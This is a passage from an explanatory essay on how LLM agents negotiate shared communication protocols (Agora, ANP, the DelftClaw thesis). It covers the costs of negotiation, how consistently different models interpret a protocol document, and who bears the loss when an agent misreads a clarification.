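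A receiver that does not have the document can download it and check that the hash matches. It may then have its LLM interpret each message or write a program to do so. If the receiver cannot use the protocol, it replies `rejected`, which serves much the same purpose as `not-understood`.

Marro and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents, Alice, which handled bookings for guided tours of London, and Bob, which provided weather forecasts. Alice ran on Llama 3 405B and Bob on GPT-4o. They first exchanged questions and forecasts in English. Alice then proposed a format in which the question contained a date and a location, and the answer contained the temperature, precipitation and weather condition. Bob added details, including the order of year, month and day, the units (degrees Celsius and millimetres), and four permitted conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy. Alice accepted this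 version at once.

Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, while an average exchange in English cost 2 cents, so the setup paid for itself by the third use. In a larger test, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 service agents. The requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when all the agents used ordinary language. Negotiation accounted for 6 per cent of Agora's cost, partly because agents could reuse documents that others had written.

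These figures measure expense. Marro and colleagues did not count misreadings, but the transcript of the negotiation gives some idea of what the agents settled. Alice and Bob fixed the date order and the units, which removed two of the misunderstandings that recur in this history. They did not settle whether "temperature" meant the day's high, low or average. An example forecast in their document lists 5 millimetres of precipitation and the condition "cloudy". If Alice's program looked only for "rainy", it would not warn tourists about that day's rain. Neither agent raised this problem, and Alice called the format "simple and unambiguous".

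Such a gap is harder to notice once both sides have written their programs. A model reading each forecast might have flagged a cloudy day with 5 millimetres of rain, but a short program does not. However, a developer who finds the mistake can correct it permanently, as with a KQML agent.

### Do two agents read one document the same way?

A hash proves that two agents have the same text. Agora also depends on the agents interpreting that text the same way, and work on its successors has focused more on this problem.

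The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, has a similar negotiation stage. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent states its needs and proposes a protocol, and the other accepts, refuses or makes a counterproposal. Each agent then generates its own code, and they test the two programs together on agreed data before using them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and depends on how well the models write code, and they suggest saving the results for reuse.

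Joint testing could expose some silent misreadings if the test includes a case where the two readings differ. For example, a hotel and an assistant that disagree about tax would fail a test that required both to reproduce the total on a real, taxed bill.

In *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Emilov (2026) measured how far agents' independent readings of a shared document agree. In his system, DelftClaw, each agent turns the document into code. The document must include worked examples, which Agora leaves optional. If an agent's code fails one of these examples, the agent rejects the code and the agents fall back on ordinary messages.

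Emilov began with four protocols specified by people, ranging from a simple echo to a multi-part file transfer. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) wrote 360 programs from the specifications. Every program passed its examples and behaved as specified in further tests, some with unusual inputs. This is good evidence that separate models can interpret a carefully written document the same way, although Emilov wrote the tests himself and could include only cases he had thought of.

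He then had the models write or extend the protocols. The model that wrote each document turned it into code twice, and a different model did so once. The table gives the share of pairs that behaved the same way:

| Protocol | Both programs by the document's author | One by its author, one by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

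The payment results fit the argument from shared training, but the file transfer results count against it. All three models came from one company, so they probably shared more training than models from rival companies would. Yet on the hardest protocol, a second model usually built something that behaved differently from the author's version. This may be partly because a model leaves out of its document what it would assume anyway. That does little harm when the same model reads the document, but another model may fill the gap differently.

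Few developers have adopted this approach. Agora and ANP are the two negotiating protocols in the classification by Sander and colleagues, and most of the others fix one interface or a set of schemas in advance. In 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology* described Agora as interesting but still at a very early stage, and expressed doubt that such proposals would be widely accepted. Agora's cost advantage probably matters less now that models are cheaper, which leaves agreement on meaning as the better reason to negotiate.

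### Who pays when a clarification is misread?

Fleming and colleagues point out that each round of clarification takes a full LLM call. Even when asking works, the company whose agent asks has to pay for that call and wait for the answer, while the consequences of a wrong guess may fall on someone else. This gives companies a reason to build agents that guess rather than ask.

A question can also make a misunderstanding worse. Hotel A from the earlier example charges 100 for a double room plus 10 in tax, and Hotel B charges 105.60 with tax included. A careful assistant asks Hotel A, "Is 100 the full price?" The hotel's agent takes this as a question about discounts and replies, "Yes, 100 is the full price." The assistant books the room, and the traveller pays 110 instead of the 105.60 that Hotel B charges.

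The traveller pays 4.40 more than Hotel B would have charged. Hotel B loses a booking and never finds out why. Hotel A, whose agent misread the question, gains a customer and has no reason to change anything. Without the exchange, the assistant might have warned the traveller that tax could be extra, but Hotel A's answer seemed to settle the question.

FIPA's `not-understood` limited the damage by confirming that nothing had happened yet. When an agent misreads a clarification, both sides go ahead without that protection. Neither A2A nor Agora has rules on who owes what if an answer misleads someone. Unless a contract or a marketplace's rules provide otherwise, the loss stays with whoever suffered it, usually the person the agent was acting for.

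Social commitments would only partly help. Under Singh's scheme, the hotel commits to the truth of its answer, but "100 is the full price" is true in the sense the hotel's agent meant. A marketplace could rule that an ambiguous answer counts against the side that gave it, which would encourage hotels to be precise. Hotels could fairly object that they would be held responsible for other people's badly worded questions.

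It would be fairer to require questions whose answers someone can later check against a record. If the assistant asks for the total the guest will pay for one night, the correct answer is 110, and the bill will show whether the hotel charged that amount.
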